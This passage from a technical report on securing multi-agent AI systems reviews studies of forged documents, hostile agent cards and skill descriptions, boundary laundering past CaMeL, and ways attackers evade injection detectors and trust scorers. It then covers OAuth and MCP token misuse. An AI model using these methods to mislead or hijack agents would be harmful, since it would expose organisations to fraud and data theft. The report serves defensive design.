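| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads | Cheaper sub-agent reads | Sub-agent on the orchestrator's own model reads |
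|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note by a supposed expert | 1 | 20 | 0 |
| Codex, note by a supposed expert | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | 122 | Not tested |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | 128 | Not tested |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | 180 | Not tested |
| Claude Code, correction notice without the two flaws | 175 | 173 | Not tested |
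| Codex, correction notice without the two flaws | 180 | 180 | Not tested |

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. The results for the expert's note support this, since errors rose when a weaker model read the files but not when an equally strong one did. The correction notices, however, misled even a strong model working alone. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a flawed notice in 172 of 180 cases without any sub-agent. Both products almost always accepted a notice without flaws, so a strong reader helps only if the forgery contains a flaw it can detect.

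The reports from Claude Code's sub-agents suggest that delegation leads to errors when sub-agents leave out signs of forgery. When Opus 5 opened the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 runs. Haiku, as the sub-agent, mentioned the problem in only 96 of its 180 reports. The orchestrator then gave the wrong answer after 21 of those 96 reports and after 54 of the other 84. This is only a correlation, and the same pattern did not appear with the expert's note.

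False conclusions also passed easily to agents that never saw the source. In a separate simulation, an attacking model persuaded a worker agent of a wrong answer, which the worker reported to an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' results. The five strong models tested as aggregators repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases overall.

Explicit instructions hidden in the files failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, while the forgeries that succeeded made a false claim without giving an instruction. Simple hidden commands like those used in 2024 may therefore fail against today's strongest models, although Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker, who could revise each email, still succeeded in nearly every scenario. The fraudster in the expense example might do better to replace the hidden command with a false account number.

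### Hostile names and skill descriptions

Hostile text can also reach an orchestrator before any task begins. When the orchestrator chooses an agent, its software may put the names and skill descriptions from Agent Cards into the model's context, so whoever writes a card can influence the choice. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) includes in its taxonomy cards that contain direct instructions, bias the choice in the attacker's favour, claim false skills or redirect the orchestrator to another address. Even if cards are signed, a fraudster could publish a "supplier verification" agent whose description recommends consulting it before every payment, and the orchestrator would send it the invoices.

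In Paul and Nandy's tests, hostile text in tool descriptions succeeded in up to 42% of attempts on models from 2024. Searching descriptions for commands would not catch every attack. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) describes one in which the attacker publishes a skill and a reusable prompt that are worded to match. An agent that receives the prompt tends to choose the attacker's skill, although neither text tells it to. The attack works only if the user has installed the skill in their agent and reuses the prompt.

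Even the label that shows which model a sub-agent runs on can mislead an orchestrator. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave orchestrators four sub-agents, one of which had a risky goal, and in some tasks changed the labels without changing the models. When they swapped the labels that marked sub-agents as members of the orchestrator's own model family, the orchestrator obtained the risky response nearly three times as often. When another sub-agent contradicted that response, the orchestrator still acted on it in 72.0% of cases on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in two products, did so in 48.6% of cases in one and 55.4% in the other. A language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed reasonably well with experts' scores on a sample of 96. Of the three defences that Mao and colleagues tried, hiding the identity labels helped most consistently.

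The expense company can keep its own list of approved agents, with neutral names and descriptions its staff have written, and show the model only that list. A person would review each new or changed card. The orchestrator could then no longer find new agents by itself, but a system that pays a known set of suppliers rarely needs to.

### Fixed message formats

There is less research on defences than on attacks. Among the papers Hossain and colleagues reviewed, those on attacks outnumber those on defences by 3.9 to 1. One of the simplest defences is to replace free text between agents with a fixed set of fields. The mail agent's report could consist of a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and a due date, and ordinary code would reject anything else. The report would have no free-text field to carry hidden instructions. It would not need an account number, because the payment agent's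 software can look that up in the company's supplier register.

Paul and Nandy tested format checks, a limit on message length and a classifier for detecting instructions at the boundaries of six agents that analysed financial documents. The success rate of injection through documents and tool results fell from 43% to 9.5%. The rate for injection between agents stayed at 31%, although the checks also covered those messages. The paper doesn't explain why, or show how much of the improvement came from the format checks alone. The checks added 12 milliseconds per handover, but the experiment did not measure their effect on completed tasks.

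A person would have to handle any request that the format does not cover, such as a supplier asking for payment in two instalments. Adding a "comments" field would solve that problem but let hostile text through again. An attacker who knows the format can also send false values that fit it. An amount of €18,400 is as well-formed as €1,840, so code still has to compare the amount with the purchase order.

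### Labels that record where data came from

A label can show the receiving agent that text came from an email and not from the clerk. In the simplest version, Lee and Tiwari placed the sending agent's name in front of each message, which reduced successful attacks by only 5%. Another method inserted a special character to mark text from other agents, and at first it stopped every attack. After the researchers changed the hostile text to neutralize the marks, 76% of attacks succeeded.

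In the researchers' tests, combining the name labels with the special character stopped all attacks, and combining them with a warning to the model reduced the attack success rate to 3%. But the researchers wrote these attacks by hand, and they caution that automatically generated ones may get past the labels. They did not report how the labels affected ordinary work. The labels share the weakness of all markers inside a prompt, and an attacker may also imitate them.

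Labels are more reliable when code stores them outside the text. A program can label every value with its origin and copy that label to anything computed from the value. If the mail agent extracts an account number from an email, the number keeps its "email" label even after another model reformats it. A rule can then block any transfer whose account number has that label, however persuasive the email was.

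Such tracking can still miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets "needs approval" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the invoice mentions new bank details. If the invoice does not mention them, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, although the sender's wording determined it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this type in the software they built on (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A rule that refuses data labelled untrusted also refuses honest requests, such as a real supplier's notice that it has changed banks. Someone then has to confirm the change separately.

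### Separating the reader from the planner

An agent can also divide its work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but not the email, and writes a short program that fixes the possible steps. A reading model extracts information from the email but cannot call tools. CaMeL, a 2025 design, works this way and adds an interpreter that runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Hostile text in the email cannot add a step to the program, although it can still corrupt the information that the reading model extracts.

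Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this protection can fail when several such agents work together. They asked an orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of job applications over Slack. A database agent fetched the applications from a database that also contained a hostile instruction, and a notification agent sent the message. The hostile instruction did not change the plans of the database agent or the orchestrator. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

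The team calls this boundary laundering and proves that it is a general problem for hierarchies of agents. The proof assumes that a user can ask any agent to fetch a tool's result and use it in a later call to another tool or agent. If the result is untrusted and the later call goes to another agent, that agent's planner receives untrusted text as an instruction. Any system with at least two such agents and one untrusted tool therefore has some request that breaks the protection, even if each agent is secure by itself.

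Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planner can read, and data, which the planner never reads and the program uses only when it runs. The interpreter is meant to block any instruction that depends on a tool's result. In the expense system, the orchestrator would send the instruction "pay the attached invoice" and put the amount and invoice number in the data part.

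The researchers measured security on MultiAgentDojo, a benchmark they made by dividing the tools of an existing one among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate varied widely by model, from 36.1% on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and zero on GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result may be due to the attacks used in the benchmark, because attackers in a large public competition had some success against every frontier model tested.

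Separation makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Many failures occurred because a tool's result required a step that the planner had not included. Sometimes a sub-agent returned data for the wrong machine or time period, and the orchestrator's program continued without detecting the error.

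The experiments did not include attackers who adapted to multi-CaMeL. If the interpreter works correctly, rewording the hostile text should not help, but an attacker can still influence which of the planned steps the program takes. If the plan pays overdue invoices immediately and queues the rest for the clerk, the fraudster can write "overdue" on the invoice. The attacker can also supply false data without changing the plan, as in Wang and Mannby's forged records. The design also treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a hostile skill description could still reach the planner.

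### Trust scores for messages

In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose that software rate each message for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and language quality before the receiving agent reads it. Their method, A-Trust, gives the message and its context to a language model and reads the model's attention weights, internal numbers that show how strongly the model draws on each part of the text. It averages these weights for each of the model's many attention components, called heads. Six small statistical classifiers, one for each criterion, then use the averages to estimate the probability that the message is flawed. The system blocks a message if any estimate exceeds its threshold and keeps a record of each agent's violations.

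The researchers trained and tested the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, each either sound or flawed in exactly one way. A-Trust separated sound messages from flawed ones more clearly than GPT-4o did when asked to rate the same messages. The researchers also report that the full system made groups of agents much more resistant to malicious messages.

The system's method for setting thresholds may not suit payments. It chooses thresholds that maximize *D* + (1 − *F*) − *F* − (1 − *D*), which equals 2(*D* − *F*), where *D* is the share of flawed messages it blocks and *F* is the share of sound messages it blocks. This formula gives both rates the same weight, however rare attacks are and however much a missed one costs. Each false alarm also withholds a message that the task may need, so a company would have to measure how many tasks fail as a result.

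A careful fraudster could probably get past such a score. The false invoice is relevant, clear, consistent and well written. Only the account number is wrong, and the scoring model has no way to check it. The main analysis by He, Dai and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, so an attacker could build a similar scorer and revise a message until it passed. A record of past violations would not help against a mail agent that had none before Monday.

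### Injection detectors

An injection detector looks for instructions where the receiver expects only data. The classifier in Paul and Nandy's boundary checks worked this way and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. At that rate, if only one email in 10,000 is hostile, the company would have to review about 230 harmless emails for each attack the detector might catch. Blocking flagged emails automatically would avoid the reviews but delay genuine invoices.

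Paul and Nandy also tested a monitor that compared agents' messages with the expected pattern, such as which agent normally writes to which. It reduced attacks that manipulate the orchestrator from 28% to 4.5%. In the expense system, however, the fraudulent invoice takes the same route as a genuine one, from the mailbox to the orchestrator and then to the payment agent, so the monitor would be unlikely to flag it.

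Signing, boundary checks, restricted tools and the monitor together cut the overall success rate of 14 kinds of attack from 31.2% to 4.2%. The researchers had refined their hostile texts to get past the agents' system prompts but not past these defences. They cite Maloyan and Namiot's review of 78 studies, which found that attackers who adapt to leading defences succeed more than 85% of the time. Detectors can still stop crude attacks and alert staff to attempts, but they don't help when the hostile message contains a false claim and no instruction.

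### Checking claims against an independent record

Wang and Mannby also tested whether agents would make fewer mistakes if they checked the evidence. In the simulated chain, the five aggregators had been wrong in about 96% of cases after an attack, but they made no errors in 780 cases when they received the original record with the worker's report. In a test with a working file store, 15 of 40 answers were wrong without a defence. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, warning that the store might be unreliable reduced it to 1, and having the orchestrator read the record itself reduced it to 0. The samples are too small to rank these methods. A general warning might make agents reject genuine records, so a company should test it on ordinary work first.

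These methods worked because a genuine record existed and the agents could find it. In the expense system, rereading the email would only show the same false account number. The independent record is the supplier register, or the supplier's answer when the clerk calls the phone number on file. The company should therefore not let any email change an account number, and it should enforce this rule in code outside the models, so that the rule still applies after an attacker has hijacked an agent.

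## Issuing credentials limited to one agent, one service and a short time

A thief who already has an agent's token can use it even if agents sign their messages and check their content. OAuth lets the company replace the mail agent's long-lived mailbox token with one that permits only a few actions, works at only one service and expires within minutes. The company can also tie the token to a key that only the mail agent holds.

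### How an agent obtains a token

OAuth distinguishes four roles. The user, or resource owner, has the authority that the agent will borrow, and in the expense system this is the accounts clerk. The client is the program that asks for a token, here the mail agent's software. The authorization server, here the company's login service, issues the token. The resource server, here the mailbox's MCP server, accepts or refuses it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) attributes many errors to confusing the two servers. The authorization server establishes who is asking and what the user granted, but the MCP server must still decide whether the token is valid there and whether its own rules allow the call.

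When the mail agent first connects to the mailbox, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The mail agent's software sends a request without a token. The mailbox server refuses it and replies with the address of a file that lists the authorization servers it trusts. It may also state which scopes the request needs.
2. The software reads that file, and then the login service's description of its own addresses and features.
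3. The software generates a random secret and opens the clerk's browser at the login service. The request contains a hash of the secret (a value from which nobody can work out the secret), the scope and the mailbox server's address.
4. The clerk signs in, sees which program wants what access, and approves.
5. The login service sends the browser back to the software with a one-time authorization code.
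6. The software sends the code and the original secret to the login service, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token.
7. The software includes the token in every request, and the mailbox server checks it every time.

The secret and its hash are part of PKCE, which prevents anyone who intercepts the code at step 5 from exchanging it for a token without the secret. The model is not involved in these steps and never needs to see the token.

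The clerk consents once, at step 4. Dissanayaka points out that the agent may then make hundreds of calls the clerk did not foresee.

### A token for the mail agent

An access token is often a signed list of fields that anyone who holds it can read. At 10:00 on Monday the mail agent might receive this one, shown here with shortened addresses:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | `login.company` | The authorization server that issued the token |
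| `sub` (subject) | `clerk-17` | The user whose authority the agent is using |
| `client_id` | `mail-agent` | The program that received the token |
| `aud` (audience) | `mailbox.company/mcp` | The only service that should accept it |
| `scope` | `invoices:read` | What the token permits |
| `iat` (issued at) | `1791194400` | 10:00 on Monday, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `exp` (expires) | `1791195000` | 10:10, or 600 seconds later |
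| `jti` (token ID) | `b7e2-41c9` | A unique number for finding this token in logs |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | A hash of the mail agent's public key | The key that the sender must prove it holds |

The mailbox server verifies the login service's signature and compares the fields with the request. Some authorization servers issue a random string instead of a signed token, and the resource server has to query the authorization server to find out what the string stands for. This requires an extra call but lets the authorization server cancel a token immediately.

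### Scope

A thief who steals a credential with the scope `invoices:read` cannot send email in the company's name or delete messages, but can still read every invoice the scope covers. An attacker who hijacks the mail agent with a hostile email can read those invoices too.

Scopes help only if they are narrow. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists common mistakes, such as defining scopes called `all` or `full-access`, bundling unrelated permissions to avoid asking the user again later, and treating the scope in a token as sufficient to authorize a request. The mailbox server should also apply its own rules, for example that the clerk may read invoices for one department only.

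### Audience

Suppose the clerk also uses another firm's travel-booking MCP server, which accepts tokens from the company's login service. The clerk's software sends that server a token. Unless the token's audience is limited to that server, the travel firm could present the same token to the mailbox server and read the clerk's mail.

RFC 8707, an internet standard, prevents this with a `resource` parameter in which the client names the service it wants to reach. The authorization server copies that name into the token's audience field, and every other service should refuse the token. Dissanayaka considers audience confusion the most common exploit of MCP in production, but gives no figures. The travel firm's attack still works if the authorization server ignores the parameter or the mailbox server doesn't read the audience field. The audience field also doesn't stop a thief from using a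 stolen mailbox token at the mailbox itself.

### Lifetime

A thief can use a stolen ten-minute token for at most ten minutes. A fixed API key that nobody revokes for three weeks can be used for 3,024 times as long. If the mailbox server allows one request a second, the thief can make at most 600 requests with the token and about 1.8 million with the key. A thief who steals the token at a random moment in its life has, on average, only five minutes left to use it.

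Ten minutes may still be too long, because a script can copy a day's invoices in seconds and a fraudulent transfer takes one request. Expiry also doesn't help much against a continuing leak. If the logging code copies every token into the traces and the agent runs around the clock, the traces will contain 3,024 tokens after three weeks, and a thief who reads them as they arrive will always have a valid one.

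As with SAGA's tokens, a short lifetime also lets the company withdraw a permission sooner. A mailbox server that verifies tokens by their signatures, without checking with the login service, will accept a revoked token until it expires.

### Binding to the sender

A bearer token can leak through a log line, a browser extension or a proxy that terminates TLS. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) notes that the service then cannot distinguish a thief using the token from the real client. A sender-constrained token avoids this problem because the client must also prove that it holds the matching private key.

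One method, RFC 8705, uses mutual TLS. The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate into the token, and the mailbox server compares it with the certificate on the connection. This suits a company that already issues certificates through SPIRE. The token stops working when SPIRE replaces the certificate, but with ten-minute tokens the agent soon needs a new token anyway. A gateway that ends the TLS connection is a bigger problem, because the mailbox server checks the token against the gateway's certificate unless the gateway passes on the client's.

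*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works at the application level. The authorization server binds the token to a public key when issuing it, and the client must later prove that it holds the private key (Spring, *OAuth 2.0 DPoP-bound Access Tokens*). For each request, the mail agent's software signs a short proof that covers the type of request, the address, the time and a hash of the token. The mailbox server checks the proof against the `cnf` field. A thief who finds only the token in a trace cannot produce a new proof.

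An attacker who controls the mail agent's machine can still make its software sign DPoP proofs, and a hijacked agent's own requests carry valid proofs. A DPoP proof also does not cover the request's content, so payment orders still need their own signature.

### What MCP requires since July 2026

MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 makes authorization optional, so a server that lets anyone call its tools still complies with the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that uses authorization over HTTP should follow the standard's rules. The requirements below apply to servers that adopt the scheme, and are drawn from that document and the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*.

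| Requirement | Who must meet it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the list of trusted authorization servers | MCP server | Mandatory |
| Refuse tokens issued for another service | MCP server | Mandatory |
| Never pass a client's token to another service | MCP server | Mandatory |
| State the missing scopes when refusing a request | MCP server | Recommended |
| Name the target server in both the authorization and token requests | Client | Mandatory |
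| Use PKCE, and stop if the authorization server does not advertise it | Client | Mandatory |
| Check the issuer named in the authorization response | Client | Mandatory if the response names one |
| Name the issuer in the authorization response | Authorization server | Recommended |
| Issue short-lived access tokens | Authorization server | Recommended |

The rules set no maximum lifetime. They also specify bearer tokens, so a company that wants sender binding has to add it at both ends.

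The July changes include a check on the issuer. A client may use many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them can try to trick the client into sending the attacker a code issued by an honest server. PKCE does not prevent this, because the client would also send the attacker its PKCE secret. The client must now record the name of the server it expects before opening the browser, then compare it with the name in the response. If an honest server omits its name and has not advertised that it includes one, the client may proceed without this protection. The standard's maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision.

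### How clients identify themselves

An authorization server must also identify the program making each request. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) specifies that clients should first use an identifier that an administrator registered in advance, if they have one. The mail agent has one because the same company runs the agent and the login service.

When the client and server have no earlier relationship, the preferred way to identify the client is a Client ID Metadata Document. The client's identifier is the web address of this file, which gives the client's name and the addresses to which the authorization server may send codes. The authorization server fetches the file and checks that the identifier inside exactly matches the file's address. An earlier Model Context Protocol proposal describes trust as coming from the client's domain instead of prior registration. For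 stricter control, the server can accept only clients from approved domains.

The older alternative, Dynamic Client Registration, lets a program register itself by sending its details to the authorization server. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026), the protocol deprecates this method but keeps it for authorization servers that cannot yet use the documents. Under the project's new policy, a deprecated feature remains for at least twelve months.

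A metadata document identifies a product, not a particular running copy of it. This matters for programs on a user's computer, which receive their codes at a local address. A malicious program on the same computer can claim a well-known client's identifier and wait for the code at a local address. The user sees the well-known name and approves. The authorization server must therefore show where the code will be sent, and it should warn the user if the only destinations are local.

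**Local MCP servers** run on the same computer as the client and exchange text with it directly. Under MCP, they should not use the OAuth procedure and should instead take credentials from their environment, which usually means settings that the host application passes to them at launch. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that these credentials were often long-term API keys from configuration files, including for the official Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab servers. Such a key has only the limits that its service offers. The company can improve on this by having a separate program fetch a short-lived token at launch and pass it to the server.

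### Why an MCP server must not forward a token

The mailbox server needs access to the mail provider's interface for programs. The easiest way to build it is to forward whatever token the client sent. If the server also fails to check the audience, the travel firm from the earlier example can attack it as follows:

1. The clerk's software sends the travel server a token meant only for that server.
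2. The travel firm, or a thief who has broken into its systems, sends the token to the mailbox server and asks for last month's invoices.
3. The mailbox server forwards the token to the mail provider without checking its audience.
4. The mail provider recognizes the mailbox server as a regular caller. Its developers assumed that the mailbox server had already checked the token, so it returns the invoices.
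5. The mailbox server passes them to the travel firm.

The mailbox server has become a confused deputy, because the travel firm used the server's access to the mail provider. The provider's logs record the request as coming from the mailbox server, which makes the theft hard to trace. If the mail provider accepts the same tokens directly, clients can also bypass the mailbox server's rate limits and monitoring.

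Under MCP's rules, the attack fails at step 3 because the mailbox server rejects the token. For a genuine request, the server uses a separate token that the mail provider's own authorization server has issued to it. Likewise, when an orchestrator has a sub-agent act for the clerk, the sub-agent needs a new, narrower token.

An attacker can still exploit the consent stage of a server that follows this rule. *Security Best Practices* describes an attack on servers that use one fixed identifier with an outside provider for all their clients. Suppose the clerk has approved the mailbox server at the mail provider, which stored a cookie in the clerk's browser recording the approval. The attacker registers a new client with the mailbox server, lists the attacker's website as the address to receive authorization codes, and emails the clerk a link. When the clerk clicks it, the mail provider finds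 the cookie and skips the consent page. The mailbox server then sends an authorization code to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges it for a token. To prevent this, the mailbox server must show its own consent page for each new client before it sends the user to the provider.

Developers do make these errors. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes audience mismatches and cases in which servers forwarded tokens without properly verifying them. In one project, a mismatch of token fields blocked requests altogether. A failure like this may tempt a developer to switch the check off.

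### How many servers follow the rules

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the largest measurement, in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines, found 28,715 candidates and sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection. Of these, 7,973 responded as live MCP servers. They checked 100 by hand and found one false match.

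Of the live servers, 40.55% required no authentication to use their tools, 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the unauthenticated servers that the team sampled were tests or demonstrations, so they may matter less than their number suggests. But one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records from a company that had meant the server for internal use.

The team then examined 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers in detail. It watched the traffic between each server and a client, altered requests to see which the server would accept, and confirmed the results by hand. Every server had at least one flaw. On 114, anyone could register a client and have authorization codes sent to an address of their choice. On 81, the authorization server accepted requests without PKCE or with a weakened form of it, so a stolen code could be enough to obtain a token. On 72, the consent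 page did not show where the code would be sent.

These proportions do not describe OAuth servers in general, because the study tested only servers that supported Dynamic Client Registration. It also excluded 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may be better protected. The study predates the July revision and did not test whether servers checked audiences or forwarded tokens, so it is still unknown how many servers obey the ban on forwarding.

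*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much worse figure from four scans in July 2026, in which 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. But the scanner left out servers that answered its first request with an authentication error, which is how a server that follows MCP's rules would normally respond. The figure also counts servers with API keys as lacking OAuth. In one of the scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone call their tools without credentials.

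*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) examined the source code of more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers rather than running servers. Of these, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on long-lived fixed secrets and 8.5% used OAuth. The study is a year old and comes from Astrix, which sells protection for such credentials. It found a lower OAuth share than Zhou and colleagues did, partly because open-source collections include many local servers, for which MCP does not recommend OAuth.

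These results seem to depend more on the hosting service than on each operator's care. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers behind the gateway of Smithery, a hosting company that requires a token for every connection. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open, though that was only seven servers. This suggests that the expense company should put its MCP servers behind a gateway that refuses requests without a token, so that one forgotten setting does not expose the mailbox.

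### Coarse scopes

A company can request only the scopes that a service offers. A mail provider may offer permission to read all mail but not to read invoices alone, and a bank may offer permission to make payments without a limit on the amount or the recipient. Some services do not offer OAuth. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* reports that administrators can authorize three in four plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot with a long-lived API key, typically one created under a user's or service's account.

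The expense company can make up for this in the mailbox's MCP server. That server would hold the broad token for the mail provider, offer the mail agent a single tool for finding invoices, and accept only tokens with the scope `invoices:read`. Someone who stole the mail agent's token could then only call that tool. An attacker who took over the mailbox server would still get the broad token, so the company has to protect that server as carefully as the mailbox.

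MCP's procedure for choosing scopes can also produce tokens that are too broad. If a server does not specify which scopes a request needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. MCP's rationale is that a general-purpose client lacks the information to choose among them, and the user can decide on the consent page. The list should therefore contain only basic permissions. When a client needs more scopes later, it should request them together with its old ones, so its token tends to gain permissions during a run. Starting each task with a new, minimal request prevents permissions added for one task from carrying over to the next.

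### Repeated consent requests

Narrow scopes mean that users must approve access more often. Under MCP's step-up procedure, when a call needs a permission the client lacks, the server rejects the call and names the missing scope, and the client sends the user back to the consent page. *Security Best Practices* warns that users abandon consent pages that list too many permissions, but a user who sees a short page ten times a day may stop reading it.

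An attacker can exploit that habit by sending an email that gets the mail agent to try deleting messages. The refusal would then bring up a genuine consent page from the company's own login service. Dissanayaka argues that software around the agent should check whether the wider permission matches what the user wanted, because OAuth can only establish that the user approved it. In the expense system, this check could be simple because no one ever asks the mail agent to delete anything. The company can have the login service refuse the agent that scope without asking the clerk.

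A company can also make most of these decisions for its employees. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes Cross App Access, an MCP option that moves authorization from the individual to the organization. An administrator decides once which agents may reach which services, so the clerk sees fewer requests. However, one bad decision by the administrator affects every user it covers. For rare actions where a mistake would be costly, such as adding a new supplier's bank account, asking a person each time still makes sense.

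### Tasks that outlive their tokens

An agent that reconciles accounts over a 48-hour weekend would need 288 ten-minute tokens, and the clerk is not there to approve them. OAuth's usual solution is a refresh token, a second credential that the client sends only to the authorization server to get new access tokens. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the July revision of MCP clarifies how clients can request one. The authorization server may refuse the request, so the agent's software must be able to pause the task and resume it after the clerk signs in again.

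A refresh token brings back part of the original risk. If it stays valid for three weeks, a thief can keep obtaining short-lived tokens for that whole time. For clients that cannot keep a secret, such as desktop programs, MCP requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token regularly. If the thief and the real client both try to use the same refresh token, the server can detect the reuse and cancel the permission. DPoP can also bind refresh tokens to a key, so a stolen token would be useless without that key.

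The company can also stop the agent at each renewal, because the login service can refuse a new token if the clerk has left, the task has closed or the security team has suspended the agent. For scheduled work that belongs to no particular user, the agent can request tokens in its own name and prove its identity with its SPIRE certificate, so it needs no refresh token. Those tokens would not identify a user, so the company would have to record separately who ordered the work.

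## Passing reduced authority from one agent to the next

Short-lived, narrow tokens limit what one agent can do at one service. When an orchestrator hands part of a task to a sub-agent, the sub-agent also needs some authority, and the easiest way to provide it is to pass on the orchestrator's own token. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this as common practice in agent frameworks, where the first agent holds one broad bearer token and passes it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools.

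### Why sub-agents should not share the orchestrator's token

Suppose the expense company also has a dollar account, and the orchestrator may make payments of up to $5,000 from it. A US software firm sends invoice 1042 for $480. The payment agent needs authority only for that payment, but if it holds the orchestrator's token, it can pay anyone up to $5,000 until the token expires. This violates least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the authority its task requires. If five sub-agents hold the same token, an attacker who hijacks any one of them gets the orchestrator's full authority.

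Sharing a token also makes the system harder to manage. The bank server's log records every payment under the orchestrator's name, so investigators cannot tell which agent sent each one. The company cannot cut off the payment agent without also stopping the orchestrator. And a token bound to the orchestrator's key will not work for the payment agent, so developers who want to share it must either drop the binding or share the key as well.

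Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) call it an anti-pattern for a tool to forward the token it received from an agent. Their document, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. The alternative, attenuation, narrows authority each time an agent passes it on, so the receiver can never have more than the giver. Either a server or the agent holding the token can narrow the authority.

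### Token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another at an authorization server. For invoice 1042, the exchange could run as follows:

1. The payment agent sends the orchestrator an actor token, a short-lived proof of the payment agent's identity that only the company's login service accepts.
2. The orchestrator's software sends the login service this actor token, its own token (the subject token, which carries the clerk's authority) and the limits it wants on the new token.
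3. The login service authenticates the orchestrator, verifies both tokens and checks that the payment agent may act for the clerk. The subject token can list the permitted actors in a field called `may_act`.
4. The login service issues a new token, which the orchestrator passes to the payment agent.

| Field | Value in the new token |
|---|---|
| `sub` (subject) | The clerk |
| `act` (actor) | The payment agent and, nested inside it, the orchestrator |
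| `aud` (audience) | The bank's MCP server |
| `authorization_details` | Pay invoice 1042, at most $500 |
| `exp` (expires) | Five minutes after issue |
| `cnf` (confirmation) | A hash of the payment agent's public key |

An ordinary scope such as `payments:create` has no field for an amount. The `authorization_details` field, from a separate standard called Rich Authorization Requests, can hold structured limits that the bank server compares with each request.

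If the orchestrator leaves out the actor token, the login service can issue only an impersonation token. That token identifies only the clerk, so the bank server cannot distinguish the payment agent from the clerk. A delegation token keeps the two identities separate.

RFC 8693 allows the server to narrow the new token but does not require it to. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) incorrectly states that the standard makes every downstream token a subset of the upstream grant. The company has to write that limit into its login service. It should also have agents request tokens for one service at a time. A client that requests two scopes at two services together is requesting both scopes at both services, or four permissions when it may need only two.

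### Can services trust the list of earlier actors?

Jones warns services not to rely on the nested `act` field as a history of who delegated to whom. When a service decides whether to allow a request, it must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, because earlier actors are listed for information only.

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (Chhaya, 2026) describes how an attacker could falsify the delegation history. An attacker who controls the mail agent, which holds a token for the clerk, might find the payment agent's actor token in a log and send both tokens to the login service. Both are genuine, and RFC 8693 does not require the service to check that they belong to the same task. The service could therefore sign a new token recording that the clerk's authority passed through the mail agent to the payment agent, although nobody approved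 that step.

Chhaya found the problem with help from AI models and posted it to an IETF mailing list in February. The post describes no attack on a real product, and its example depends on a login service that lets the mail agent delegate to the payment agent. A `may_act` list that excludes the payment agent would stop this example, but it would not help if the mail agent had a legitimate reason to delegate to the payment agent in other tasks. Chhaya therefore also recommends that the server keep its own record of each delegation and compare new requests with it.

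Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues also find in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026) that RFC 8693 lacks common rules for preserving and validating the delegation path. Their June draft proposes six ways to record the path, which differ in how much of it they disclose. Until services support a method like these, an investigator should treat the nested actors as a lead to check against the login service's log.

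### Macaroons

An agent that holds a token called a macaroon can reduce the token's authority without contacting a server. Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced the design in 2014. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a text into a short value. Nobody can compute that value without the key, or work back from the value to the key.

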